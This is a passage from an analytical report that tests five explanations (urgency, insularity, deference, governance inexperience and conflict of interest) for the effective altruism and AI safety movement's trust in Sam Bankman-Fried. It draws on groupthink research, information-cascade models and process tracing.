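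Other parts of the theory fared better. Groups with directive leaders tended to bring up fewer facts and consider fewer solutions, and a lack of methodical procedures tended somewhat to make decisions worse. When Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten historical decisions, they found that faults of structure and procedure were strongly linked to the pursuit of agreement, while cohesion was only weakly linked to it. Insulation, which is closest to what this report calls insularity, is harder to judge because only one of the experiments examined it. In that experiment, insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions but, contrary to what Janis expected, consulted experts more often.

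A complaint that effective altruists live together, date one another and go to the same parties is therefore weak evidence on its own. Esser cites a pooled analysis of nine laboratory studies that found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. The analysis did find tentative evidence of a harmful effect in large groups held together by personal liking, a description that fits parts of the AI safety movement fairly well.

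Janis also chose most of his cases because they had ended badly, and people who know the ending easily find symptoms of groupthink. Aldag complains that some writers now use "groupthink" for whatever preceded a bad decision, in which case every bad decision confirms the theory. Janis meant the theory for highly stressful decisions, such as those made in war. A grant that takes months of desk work would mostly fall outside it, even if the people who made the grant were friends who agreed about everything.

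### How sensible people copy a mistake

Deference has a more exact theory, which doesn't require stress or social pressure. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another, each seeing what earlier people chose but not why. In the model, reasonable people soon ignore their own evidence, and the whole group may settle on the wrong answer.

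Suppose a line of people are deciding whether a donor is trustworthy. Both answers are equally likely at the outset. Each person forms an independent private impression that is right 60% of the time, then announces a verdict without giving reasons. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol.

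1. Ann has only her own impression, so she follows it and is right 60% of the time.
2. Bob can tell from Ann's verdict what her impression was. If his own agrees, he gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. The chance that both are right is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48. The chance that both are wrong is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28. The remaining 0.24 is the chance that they give different verdicts.
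3. If Ann and Bob agree, the odds that they are right are 48 to 28. Suppose Carol's impression is against them. It multiplies those odds by 40/60, which leaves 8 to 7 in their favour, so she should join them anyway. Her verdict then tells nobody anything about her impression, and everyone after her is in the same position and does the same. This is the cascade.
4. If Ann and Bob disagree, their verdicts cancel out. Carol is in Ann's position, and the process starts again.

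Each pair therefore has a 76% chance of starting a cascade (48% right plus 28% wrong), and if a pair splits, the next pair faces the same odds. The chance that the eventual cascade is right is 0.48 ÷ 0.76, or about 63%. The chance that a correct cascade has begun rises from 48% after two people to 59.5% after four, 62.3% after six and 63.1% after ten, by which time the chance that no cascade has started is below one in a thousand.

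If 17 people with the same quality of impression vote in secret, there is an 80.1% chance that the majority, at least nine of them, is right. The chance of exactly *k* correct votes is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 17, times 0.6 to the power *k*, times 0.4 to the power 17 − *k*. The 80.1% is the sum of these chances for *k* from 9 to 17. Even three secret voters do slightly better (64.8%) than a cascade of any length, because a cascade uses the impressions of only a couple of people, however many join it.

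The 63% depends partly on Bob flipping a coin when the evidence is balanced. If he trusted his own impression instead, a cascade would need two matching impressions and would be right 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or 69%, of the time, which is still well short of 80%.

An admired leader can make a group's judgment worse. If the best-informed person speaks first, everyone else follows him regardless of their own impressions, so the group is exactly as accurate as he is. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that if everyone else is equally well informed, people from the third onwards are better off when the first speaker is slightly less reliable than the others than when he is slightly more reliable. When he is slightly less reliable, the second person relies on his own impression, and the others can learn from his verdict too.

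A 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues lists real cases that look like this. Patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. In a field experiment, professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade went against their own information and copied others' incorrect choices.

People in the model never talk to each other, whereas people in the AI safety movement write constantly. If everyone could see each other's private impressions as well as their verdicts, the group would eventually settle on the right answer. The model therefore fits endorsements, job offers and grants, where others see the decision but rarely the reasons, better than it fits published arguments about AI.

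Cascades are also fragile. In the example, once Ann and Bob have wrongly endorsed the donor, a single public report against him that is right only 54% of the time would make the next person rely on her own impression again, even if two thousand people had endorsed him by then. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity based on punishment or shared advantage, which grows stronger as more people join. So if a group keeps trusting someone after credible allegations have reached it, a pure cascade is a poor explanation. Somebody probably had something to lose by speaking, or believed the allegations came from people not worth hearing.

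### Boards without practice, and people with something to gain

A company's shareholders lose money when its managers are careless, so they have a reason to complain. Donors to a charity usually can't see whether their money did any good, and the people it was meant to help may not know the charity exists. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that organisations of all kinds deal with careless management by separating the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them. In a charity, the board is supposed to do the approving and monitoring, but nobody monitors the director if the trustees are the director's friends or don't know that monitoring is their job.

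Psychologists have found some evidence that procedures matter. Esser describes a study of the jury that acquitted the carmaker John DeLorean of drug trafficking. The jury met most of the conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms, and the researchers credited this mostly to its methodical way of working. In laboratory experiments, people who knew they would have to account for a decision found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks, although one follow-up found similar effects only among men. In another experiment, groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

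None of this measures experience directly, since a novice with a checklist may bring good procedures to a board just as a retired accountant may. Supporting the governance explanation requires evidence that people in the movement lacked the procedures and that someone more experienced would have insisted on them.

A conflict of interest can bias people's judgment even when they are honest. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a road accident and asked each person to predict what a judge would award. Those assigned to argue for the injured motorcyclist predicted much larger awards than those assigned to the driver, even though both sides were offered a bonus for accuracy. The gap shrank when people read the file before learning which side they were on, which suggests that having a stake affected how they read the evidence. If so, a grant officer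 who studies an application from her partner's employer and leaves only for the vote has stepped aside too late, because her colleagues have already heard her view, which may be biased.

Disclosure may not help either. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close and who earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers who had to reveal this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A laboratory game is very different from a foundation's grant committee, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict makes it harmless.

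Career stakes can also produce behavior that looks like deference. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention work by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein on managers who copy an earlier manager's choice to protect their own reputations. To an outsider, these managers look just like people who trust the earlier manager's judgment.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

Each explanation leads to at least one expectation that the others don't share, or share only in special circumstances.

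| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | People who thought AI was near made more errors than similar people who thought it was distant | The same errors were as common among people who expected AI late |
| Insularity | Outsiders saw the problem first, and their warning came late or never to the people deciding | The people deciding heard the warning in good time and understood it |
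| Deference | People who went along had doubts and did not voice them, because someone they admired had already decided | They checked for themselves and reached the same view |
| Governance inexperience | The errors were procedural, of a kind that a seasoned board avoids | Seasoned boards with the same information made the same errors |
| Conflict of interest | The errors favoured the person deciding | The errors fell in both directions, or cost that person something |

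Testing whether urgency caused mistakes requires comparing people in the same network at the same time who disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive, which critics rarely do. Comparing the movement in 2015 with the movement in 2023 isn't enough, because it had become richer and better known as well as more worried. Effective altruists who work on malaria are a useful comparison group, since they share friends and funders with people in AI safety but don't face the same deadline. Groupthink research offers little support for the urgency explanation. After studying the Challenger disaster, one group of researchers proposed giving time pressure a bigger role in the theory, but two separate comparisons of historical cases found that situational factors, including time pressure, didn't predict groupthink. A laboratory experiment found that cohesive groups under threat decided badly, but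 so did groups that were neither cohesive nor under threat.

The prediction about unvoiced doubts is less distinctive than it looks. In a wrong cascade, 60% of later joiners have an impression that points to the right answer, but in a correct cascade 40% have one that points to the wrong answer. So quiet doubters are common even when a group is right. They are also common when people fear their funder, as the anonymously written *Doing EA Better* said effective altruists did. Deference and fear give doubters different reasons for silence. Someone who defers thinks the others probably know better and would admit to a doubt if asked, while someone who is afraid still thinks the others are wrong and might deny having doubts. Aldag describes a third possibility, pluralistic ignorance, which a psychologist identified and named in the 1930s. In this case every member privately disagrees, but each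 believes he is the only one.

A correct warning from an outsider is weak evidence of insularity on its own, because the world outside any movement is large and somebody in it will have predicted almost anything. A critic who claims that outsiders saw a problem first should find people who gave specific reasons at the time, and should also count the warnings from similar people that turned out to be wrong. If outsiders warned about ten donors and one was a fraud, ignoring them looks less foolish.

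One decision is almost never enough to show that a conflict of interest caused a mistake. An honest but incompetent person's mistakes will sometimes help them and sometimes hurt them, so the test is whether the mistakes mostly help. If each mistake were equally likely to help or hurt the person making it, eight in a row would all help by chance once in 256 times. But the critic has to say in advance what counts as help, because a determined critic could find a selfish motive for opposite choices. A safety researcher who joins an AI company gains a salary and perhaps shares, and one who denounces the company gains readers and admirers.

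Inexperience is perhaps the easiest explanation to test, in principle. Someone could give experienced trustees the papers that the original board had, conceal the outcome, and ask what they would do. If they ask for the accounts and the original board didn't, that supports the explanation. If they approve the donation too, the board's inexperience wasn't the reason.

### Process tracing

Nobody can rerun any of the five cases as an experiment. Political scientists who face this problem use process tracing, in which they test rival explanations of a single event by looking for the evidence each would have left along the way. Stephen Van Evera classified such evidence by whether it would certainly exist if the explanation were true, and whether finding it would be surprising if the explanation were false.

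A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. If trustees trusted a donor because a famous philosopher did, they must have known the philosopher's opinion before they decided. The explanation fails if they didn't know it, but showing that they did wouldn't prove the explanation, since they might have ignored his opinion. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising under any other explanation, such as a minute recording that the board skipped an audit because it expected advanced AI within three years. Finding such a minute would nearly prove the explanation, but its absence proves little because most boards don't write such things down. Van Evera called a test doubly decisive if it uses evidence that must exist if the explanation is true and would be very surprising otherwise. Historians rarely find such evidence. Much of what critics cite, such as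 a decision made quickly, is what he called a straw in the wind, which shifts opinion only slightly either way.

The boundaries between the four tests are less sharp than their names suggest. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) replaces the tests with probabilities, treated as reasonable degrees of belief given limited information. An appendix applies this approach to Fairfield's earlier research on taxing economic elites in unequal democracies, which had relied on process-tracing tests. The central quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if a rival is true. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

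In an invented example with invented numbers, a historian is studying why a charity accepted money from a donor who turned out to be a crook. She thinks deference and urgency are equally likely to have been the main cause. She then finds a trustee's diary entry, written before the vote, expressing doubts about the donor that the trustee never mentioned. The chance of finding such an entry is 40% if the main cause was deference and 10% if it was urgency, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4. Even odds become 4 to 1, and the probability of deference rises from 50% to 80%.

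If she searches just as thoroughly and finds no such entry, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two-thirds, and the probability of deference falls to 40%. Suppose that instead of a diary she has the trustee's recollection, after the scandal, of having had doubts. Many people remember doubting a man who is now in prison, so the chances of hearing this might be 50% if there was deference and 40% if there wasn't. The ratio is then 1.25, and the probability of deference rises only to about 56%. A dated document is therefore much stronger evidence than an interview. But even a diary entry can't distinguish deference from fear of the donor if both would make the entry equally likely.

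The numbers are guesses, and a different historian would choose others, but readers can see which guess they disagree with. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of a later book by Fairfield and Charman, thinks the approach is useful even to researchers who prefer to reason informally, because it exposes judgments they already make. For the AI safety cases, the evidence probably supports only informal reasoning, because much of the record is private and people leaked some of it for their own reasons. Multiplying guessed ratios across twenty blog posts would give a precise but unreliable answer, especially since many of the posts repeat one another.

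### When several causes act together

The calculation treated deference and urgency as alternatives, but often both are true. All five explanations can each be partly right about the same case. For example, a charity that thinks it has little time may hire through friends because that is quick. The friends know the same people, so they hear the same good reports of a donor. Nobody on the board has dealt with an audit, and the director who would have to ask the donor awkward questions needs the donor's money to pay next year's salaries.

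A more useful question is which cause's absence would have prevented the most mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a movement made ten mistakes. Four required both insularity and inexperience, three came from inexperience alone, and one came from urgency alone. The last two involved both deference and a conflict of interest, either of which would have been enough. Removing inexperience would have prevented seven mistakes, removing insularity four, and removing urgency one. Removing only deference or only the conflict of interest would have prevented none, because the other would still have caused the last two. These numbers add up to twelve rather than ten, because four mistakes are counted twice and two aren't counted at all. So it makes no sense to divide the blame into percentages that add up to a hundred.

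The answer also depends on how far back one traces the causes, since urgency may have caused the inexperience, which is consistent with Salamon's argument. Defenders of the urgency explanation could then attribute those seven mistakes to it as well. But they would need evidence that the founders would have looked for experienced trustees if they had expected AI to arrive later, because many young charities with no deadline never look for them.

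## Trust in Sam Bankman-Fried and the oversight of the charities he funded

FTX is unusually well documented because prosecutors, bankruptcy lawyers, journalists and a charity regulator all examined it. Most of them wanted to know what happened to the money, but explaining the movement's part in the affair requires understanding why leaders who had heard serious complaints about Bankman-Fried in 2018 were recommending him to others in 2022.

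### The split at Alameda Research

Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), met Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT, in 2013. MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away. In autumn 2017 Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA, started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm.

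The firm depended heavily on the movement, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023). Its founders planned to give half the profits to EA causes, and almost all the early staff were effective altruists. The first money came from two EA donors. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety, lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether. People who knew the firm said that raising a similar sum elsewhere would have taken months and meant accepting worse terms.

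Within months the managers had fallen out. Naia Bouscal, then a software engineer at Alameda, recalled that the firm had no clear record of its trades and didn't know how much money it had. She said Bankman-Fried treated the firm's own money and its trading capital as one pool. In early April 2018 four executives confronted him. In a planning document for the meeting, they accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They offered to buy him out and threatened to resign if he stayed. He refused the next day, and the rest of the management team left, along with roughly half of the 30 employees.

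Four people with knowledge of the discussions said that, around the same time, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three of the movement's most influential people: MacAskill; Nick Beckstead, another philosopher; and Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy. Mac Aulay told them that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, that he had manoeuvred to take full ownership of the firm after promising otherwise, and that he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. MacAskill heard warnings from at least three people during 2018 and 2019.

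There is good evidence that effective altruism's leaders received warnings about Bankman-Fried, but much weaker evidence of what they thought of them. The planning document was written before FTX existed, so hindsight can't have influenced it, and TIME's reporters also read emails among senior effective altruists. But most of the people they interviewed were anonymous, and some had been on the losing side of the dispute at Alameda. Bouscal said MacAskill "basically took Sam's side", but she was describing a phone call that Mac Aulay had made, and the two women had once dated. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions because an investigation was under way, and Karnofsky didn't reply.

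None of the people who gave the warnings said they had reported a specific crime, and prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019. West (2023), a former Alameda employee, wrote in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that he and the others who left in 2018 did so before FTX began, so they couldn't have known first-hand about its improper dealings with Alameda. The remaining question is whether they, or the leaders they warned, should have inferred the danger from Bankman-Fried's character.

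To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one wealthy founder in a hundred commits a major fraud, and credible accusations of lying to investors are five times as common among the fraudsters as among the rest. Hearing such an accusation would then raise the probability of fraud from 1% to about 5%. A leader who heard it would be right to think that Bankman-Fried probably wasn't a criminal, but a 5% risk is very high for a movement about to stake its reputation and payrolls on him.

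### The exit from CEA's board and the public embrace

Bankman-Fried was on CEA's board when the warnings arrived. By the end of 2018 senior figures were debating whether he should stay, and one of them wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed concerns about Bankman-Fried as "rumor". In 2019 CEA ran an internal investigation relating to itself and Alameda. Someone the investigators contacted said that MacAskill did part of the work himself, in which case he would have been investigating his own friend. Bankman-Fried left the board that year. CEA did not tell TIME why, so it's unclear whether anyone asked him to go. If he left because of the warnings, the people who knew had judged him unfit to oversee one charity but let the rest of the movement go on trusting him.

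Bankman-Fried started FTX in the spring of 2019, and it grew to be worth billions. By 2022 MacAskill was describing himself on a podcast as "remarkably aligned with Sam". That year he offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" In August Bankman-Fried hosted a dinner at an expensive New York restaurant to celebrate MacAskill's new book. FTX also benefited from the association. One of its advertisements carried a photograph of Bankman-Fried and a line about being in crypto to do good for the world.

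### The speed of the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the Future Fund on 28 February 2022 with a team of four that included MacAskill and had Beckstead as chief executive. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund* that they would give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle give as much as $1 billion. The fund gave applicants three weeks and received more than 1,700 applications.

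By the end of June the team had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022). They had also given more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to award to projects of their choice. The team usually approved a regrantor's proposal within 72 hours. They approved one in less than 24 hours so that a law student could turn down a job at a law firm and work on biosecurity policy. TIME reported that the fund gave more than $160 million in total in less than nine months.

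The team gave two reasons for the speed when they launched the fund. They wanted good projects to get money quickly and easily, and they wanted "bold and decisive tests" of ways to give away large sums. Neither reason mentions a date for advanced AI. The rest of the evidence also suggests that the cause was mostly new money:

- AI accounted for $20 million of the $132 million, or about 15%. Biological risks received $30 million, and the effective altruism movement itself $34 million.
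- The team set their spending target before they had seen a single application from the open call.
- The regrantors' budgets expired after six months, and their pay depended partly on how much they gave away, according to *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*. The fund set that deadline itself.
- A reader of the launch announcement had the impression that Open Philanthropy already had more money than projects to spend it on. Beckstead called the question reasonable and answered that new methods might help to start projects that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

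One piece of evidence on the other side is that AI's share was highest in the regranting programme, the fastest channel, at about $11 million of $31 million. People who believed that time was short may well have thought that their beneficiaries couldn't wait. But the 72-hour approvals applied to every subject, including economic growth and improving public institutions, and the team never said that AI grants needed to move faster than the rest. Someone with a large new fortune to give away and a small staff would have had the same reasons to hurry even if none of the money had been for AI.

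By May 2022, members of the movement were already worried that the Future Fund was spending too quickly and without adequate oversight. In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, Beckstead (2022) accepted that these worries were reasonable but denied that the process was careless. A staff member or regrantor recommended each typical grant, another person screened it for legal, reputational and other harms, outside experts reviewed it where relevant, and someone else gave the final approval. The fund also consulted more than a dozen outside advisers.

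These checks covered where the money was going but not where it came from, which turned out to be the danger. Peter Wildeford, another effective altruist, came closest to raising this when he asked, in a comment on the same post, whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" in the fund's name, since any big scandal at the exchange could hurt EA. Nobody from the fund answered him. Another user recorded that in September 2022 the comment had 21 points and ranked eighth of the 16 main comments on the page. It later had 114 points, so many of those who now think it was the right question evidently decided so after the exchange had failed.

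One small grant bears on the complaint that EA ignored its critics. Through a regrantor, the Future Fund gave $100,000 in prize money for a contest for criticism of effective altruism, apparently the one in which the warning about cryptocurrency billionaires won nothing. If so, the judges were awarding Bankman-Fried's money while judging a warning about him, though nothing suggests that the money influenced them.

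### Effective Ventures and its overlapping roles

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. The Future Fund's team resigned, and the fund closed. Effective Ventures faced some of the most serious consequences in the movement. It was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that provided legal status and administration for about a dozen projects. These included CEA, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies AI policy, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Because the projects shared legal entities, trouble over one project's donor could spread to projects that had never dealt with him.

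Two of the British charity's trustees also had roles in Bankman-Fried's philanthropy, so they had duties both to a funder and to a charity it supported. Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. MacAskill also advised other recipients. TIME traced roughly $33 million of the Future Fund's giving to organisations connected with him: $13.9 million to CEA, $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and $1.2 million to an Oxford research institute.

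*Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson 2024) is the best account of how Effective Ventures worked before FTX collapsed. Zachary Robinson became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, so he had some reason to stress how bad things were when he arrived, but the details he gives are specific. The two charities had a combined budget of more than $100 million and no chief executives, so part-time boards made the main decisions. One in-house lawyer, who had started in July 2022, covered all the British projects, and the American charity had no full-time lawyer of its own. In 2022 some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. When the rest of that money didn't arrive, the projects had in effect spent funds that belonged to the charity as a whole.

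The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, heard about the problem from the British charity on 19 November 2022 and opened a statutory inquiry a month later. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) is the most authoritative public document on this part of the case. The inquiry found that:

- new trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before the crash;
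- the charity gave trustees and staff no formal training in what a conflict was or how to deal with one;
- because two trustees had roles at FTX's foundation or its fund, it was unclear at any given time for whom they were acting;
- the charity had financial policies but didn't follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

The Commission also found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. After FTX collapsed, trustees without connections to it took over decisions about the money. They set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 that the charity still held from FTX and its affiliates, and told the National Crime Agency. The British charity later agreed with the FTX estate to return $4,246,503.16, and the American charity reached its own settlement. Protos' *Probe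 finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* gives the amount received from FTX as $26.8 million, a figure that probably covers both charities.

Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the Charity Commission's report as having "found no wrongdoing" and quoted its view that the trustees "acted diligently and quickly". The words "found no wrongdoing" are the charity's own summary and do not appear in the report. The Commission did write that the trustees "acted diligently and quickly", but it was describing what they did after FTX had failed. Amy Spiller, the Commission's head of investigations, said the regulator had wanted to make sure that the charity had protected itself against financial or reputational damage. That is a question about assets and procedures, and the Commission did not report on what MacAskill or Beckstead had heard in 2018 or whether they should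 have acted on it.

### The investigation by Mintz and Kagan's statement

Effective Ventures also hired an American law firm, Mintz, to investigate its relationship with FTX. The firm conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. The charity published this conclusion but not the details, because publishing them could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal protections. Robinson reported that legal fees for the investigation and related work came to more than $750,000.

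Mintz's finding is compatible with everything in TIME's article. The people who warned the leaders in 2018 said they had described Bankman-Fried as a dishonest man who kept poor accounts, not that they had reported a theft of customers' deposits. The finding clears the leaders of knowing about the theft, which hardly anyone had alleged, but leaves open the accusation people did make, that the leaders disregarded warnings about his character. Mintz's lawyers may have learned a good deal about that too, but outsiders can't tell.

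Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the American charity's board in 2023, also made this complaint. In a short statement published in April 2024, *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, she wrote that she had left because of serious disagreements with the board and with EA leaders over their conduct before and after the crash. She believed some leaders had seen warning signs about Bankman-Fried, ignored them and promoted him. She called for an outside investigation with public findings. Few critics were better placed to know, and she had little to gain by speaking. Her statement makes the 2018 story more credible, but it adds no detail because she named no leader and cited no document.

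Robinson opposed a further investigation. He argued that the people with useful information had legal and reputational reasons not to cooperate, and that an investigator who promised them anonymity could publish only vague findings, which would persuade nobody. This practical objection is serious. He also doubted that an investigator from outside EA would convince the community, since its customs were hard for outsiders to follow and its "standards for evidence and reasoning are unusually high". That argument is harder to accept, because a movement that trusts only its own members to judge its conduct is insular in the sense that critics had complained about, and because Effective Ventures had relied on an outside law firm a year earlier.

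The leaders' accounts were slow to appear, partly for legal reasons. On the day of the collapse, MacAskill (2022) condemned the fraud in tweets and in *A personal statement on FTX*. He said he had trusted Bankman-Fried, who had betrayed him if the allegations were true. He then said little for well over a year. From November 2022, Effective Ventures required staff and trustees to get central approval before commenting publicly on FTX. It relaxed this rule in February 2023 but continued to restrict comments on its own relationship with the exchange. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) wrote that his personal lawyers had also opposed his speaking, for reasons he didn't fully understand. He still felt "pretty clueless" about what the right decision would have been, and wished he had realised at the start that the process would take years.

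Robinson thought the policy had seriously damaged the community's understanding of what happened, but he was unsure whether it was a mistake. The charity's leaders had little legal experience, so they mostly followed the lawyers' advice. When they pressed the lawyers to explain it, they often found that it was too broad. This was deference as the critics define it, though to hired experts rather than admired philosophers. It was hard to avoid because the leaders were inexperienced and were in a hurry, fearing lawsuits.

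### Reforms and break-up

Effective Ventures appointed chief executives, hired a full-time legal team and more experienced finance staff, and began checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. It now asks board members to disclose conflicts of interest whenever they vote. By October 2024 everyone who had been on either board at the time of the crash had left, for reasons that included burnout, a misconduct claim, recusal from FTX business, and disagreements such as Kagan's. When choosing replacements, the charities gave more weight to experience of running organisations, and less to philosophy and familiarity with EA. Late in 2023 the boards decided to take on no new projects and started to turn the existing ones into separate organisations, which they expected to take up to two years.

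Robinson concluded that EA organisations often value experience, especially in law and finance, too little compared with intelligence and shared values. A reader called Ben had once believed the same and had wanted Effective Ventures to hire more outside experts. To support his case, he made a spreadsheet of the major problems he knew about and noted whether experts from outside EA had helped. He was dismayed to find that they had done better in some cases but about as badly in just as many others. Someone else reported a similar exercise with a similar result. A third reader objected that this was a poor test if the charity had called in the experts only after trouble had started, because they would have had to work within the system that caused the trouble.

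Ben's result is the best available check on the governance explanation and a reason for caution, but neither spreadsheet is public. The third reader's objection also fits the facts, since the movement's failure was having no experienced person in 2021 to insist on disclosure and budgets. Robinson himself didn't think better procedures would have exposed the fraud. The screening tool that Effective Ventures adopted relies mainly on existing investigations and reports of misconduct, and Bankman-Fried had an excellent public reputation. Robinson thought exposing FTX would have taken at least a financial audit by experts.

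### Professional investors

The strongest objection to blaming the movement's closed network is that people far outside it also trusted Bankman-Fried. FTX's backers included Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known venture capital firms, and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, which invested after what it described as about eight months of due diligence and later wrote off $275 million. A commenter on MacAskill's statement pointed out that any trader who had foreseen the collapse could have made billions, and thought it unfair to expect grant recipients, who had far less information, to outperform the market. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* raises the possibility that CEA's leaders lacked the expertise to weigh the warning signs, and that investigating them was a job for journalists, regulators and the police.

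Another reader replied that investors knew more about finance, but that MacAskill and the Future Fund's leaders knew more about Bankman-Fried, whom they had known for years. Three of the movement's leaders had heard warnings from his former colleagues. No newspaper reported those warnings until March 2023, so most investors had probably never heard of them.

Both readers are right, because they were discussing different mistakes. The comparison with Temasek answers the complaint that charities failed to discover a hidden theft. It is much less help against the complaint that MacAskill told Musk he vouched for Bankman-Fried, since an investor can buy shares in a company without vouching for its founder's character. Investors also risk less. A venture capital firm expects many of its investments to fail and can lose only what it put into each one, while a charity that has built its budget and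 public image around one donor can lose far more than he gave it.

The investors' defence is also weaker than it looks, because about 15 people had left Alameda in a dispute over Bankman-Fried's honesty, and an investor's researcher could have found one of them and asked why. Professional investors didn't do this, which suggests that carelessness about rich founders was common in 2021 and 2022, well beyond EA, and that hiring people from venture capital might not have prevented the movement's mistake.

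### Testing the five explanations

The reply about the 2018 warnings defends the movement's critics, but it weakens the simplest version of the insularity explanation, which is that insularity kept bad news from the people in charge. MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky heard the warnings years before the collapse because they belonged to the same small, closed network as Alameda's staff, which gave them better information than Temasek had.

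Insularity harmed people further down the network, because the warnings about Bankman-Fried reached a few leaders and seem to have stopped there. Hundreds of grantees and regrantors planned their careers around a man whom those leaders had reason to doubt. Insularity may also have affected how the leaders treated Mac Aulay, who had warned them. A senior effective altruist told TIME that some leaders distrusted her because of internal politics during her time at CEA. When people in a network have all worked together, they can dismiss a complaint as part of an old quarrel. Someone with no history at CEA might have noticed that four managers had resigned together, so the dispute was hardly one person's word against another's.

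Deference explains the behaviour of ordinary members better than that of the leaders. A grantee who knew nothing about Alameda and trusted Bankman-Fried because MacAskill endorsed him was joining an information cascade. The leaders had their own evidence but may still have deferred to the market, since by 2022 FTX's success could have looked like proof that the 2018 complaints were wrong. No published document shows that they reasoned this way.

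Some of the people below them kept quiet out of fear. An early Alameda employee who didn't speak up said that Bankman-Fried's standing in EA and his friendship with MacAskill discouraged people from criticising him, particularly if they wanted to work for EA organisations. One person who did complain recalled Bankman-Fried saying that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over the people complaining.

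The evidence for governance inexperience is the strongest, because a regulator and the charity's own chief executive both documented it. Inexperience explains why the collapse did so much damage. Experienced trustees would probably have demanded written disclosure of roles at FTX and stopped projects from spending money that hadn't arrived. Fodor's list of earlier failures at EA charities suggests that the problem was longstanding. But inexperience is a poor explanation of why leaders trusted Bankman-Fried after 2018, because even people with no training in accountancy can see that it matters when half a company's staff leave over the chief executive's honesty.

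The evidence supports conflict of interest more strongly than the other explanations for why leaders trusted Bankman-Fried. The best evidence is how their behaviour changed over time. In 2018 and 2019 he was a trader with a troubled firm, and leaders questioned his place on the board of one charity. By 2022 he was giving away more than $100 million a year, and some of the same people were praising him in public. The warnings were the same, but acting on them would now have put far more money at risk. A person who worked closely with MacAskill at an EA organisation told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich.

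This is still not proof. The money went to charities, so MacAskill and Beckstead stood to gain mostly the success of projects they believed in, rather than personal profit. The same change could also have an innocent explanation, since the growth of FTX could have honestly convinced the leaders that Bankman-Fried had matured. Telling the two explanations apart would require messages from 2021 or early 2022 in which the leaders discussed the old complaints. The conflict explanation would be much weaker if they looked into the complaints again and found reasons to reject them, and much stronger if they agreed not to ask. Mintz's lawyers may have seen such messages.

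Urgency is the explanation with the least support. Nearly four years passed between the confrontation at Alameda and the launch of the Future Fund, enough time to interview a dozen former employees. No public email, meeting minutes or interview shows anyone arguing that AI was coming too soon to bother with such checks. Leaders may well have overlooked Bankman-Fried's faults because they thought his money might help to save humanity, but that reason depends on the stakes rather than on urgency. It would apply equally to a donor who offered to prevent a pandemic or an AI catastrophe in 2090.

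## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

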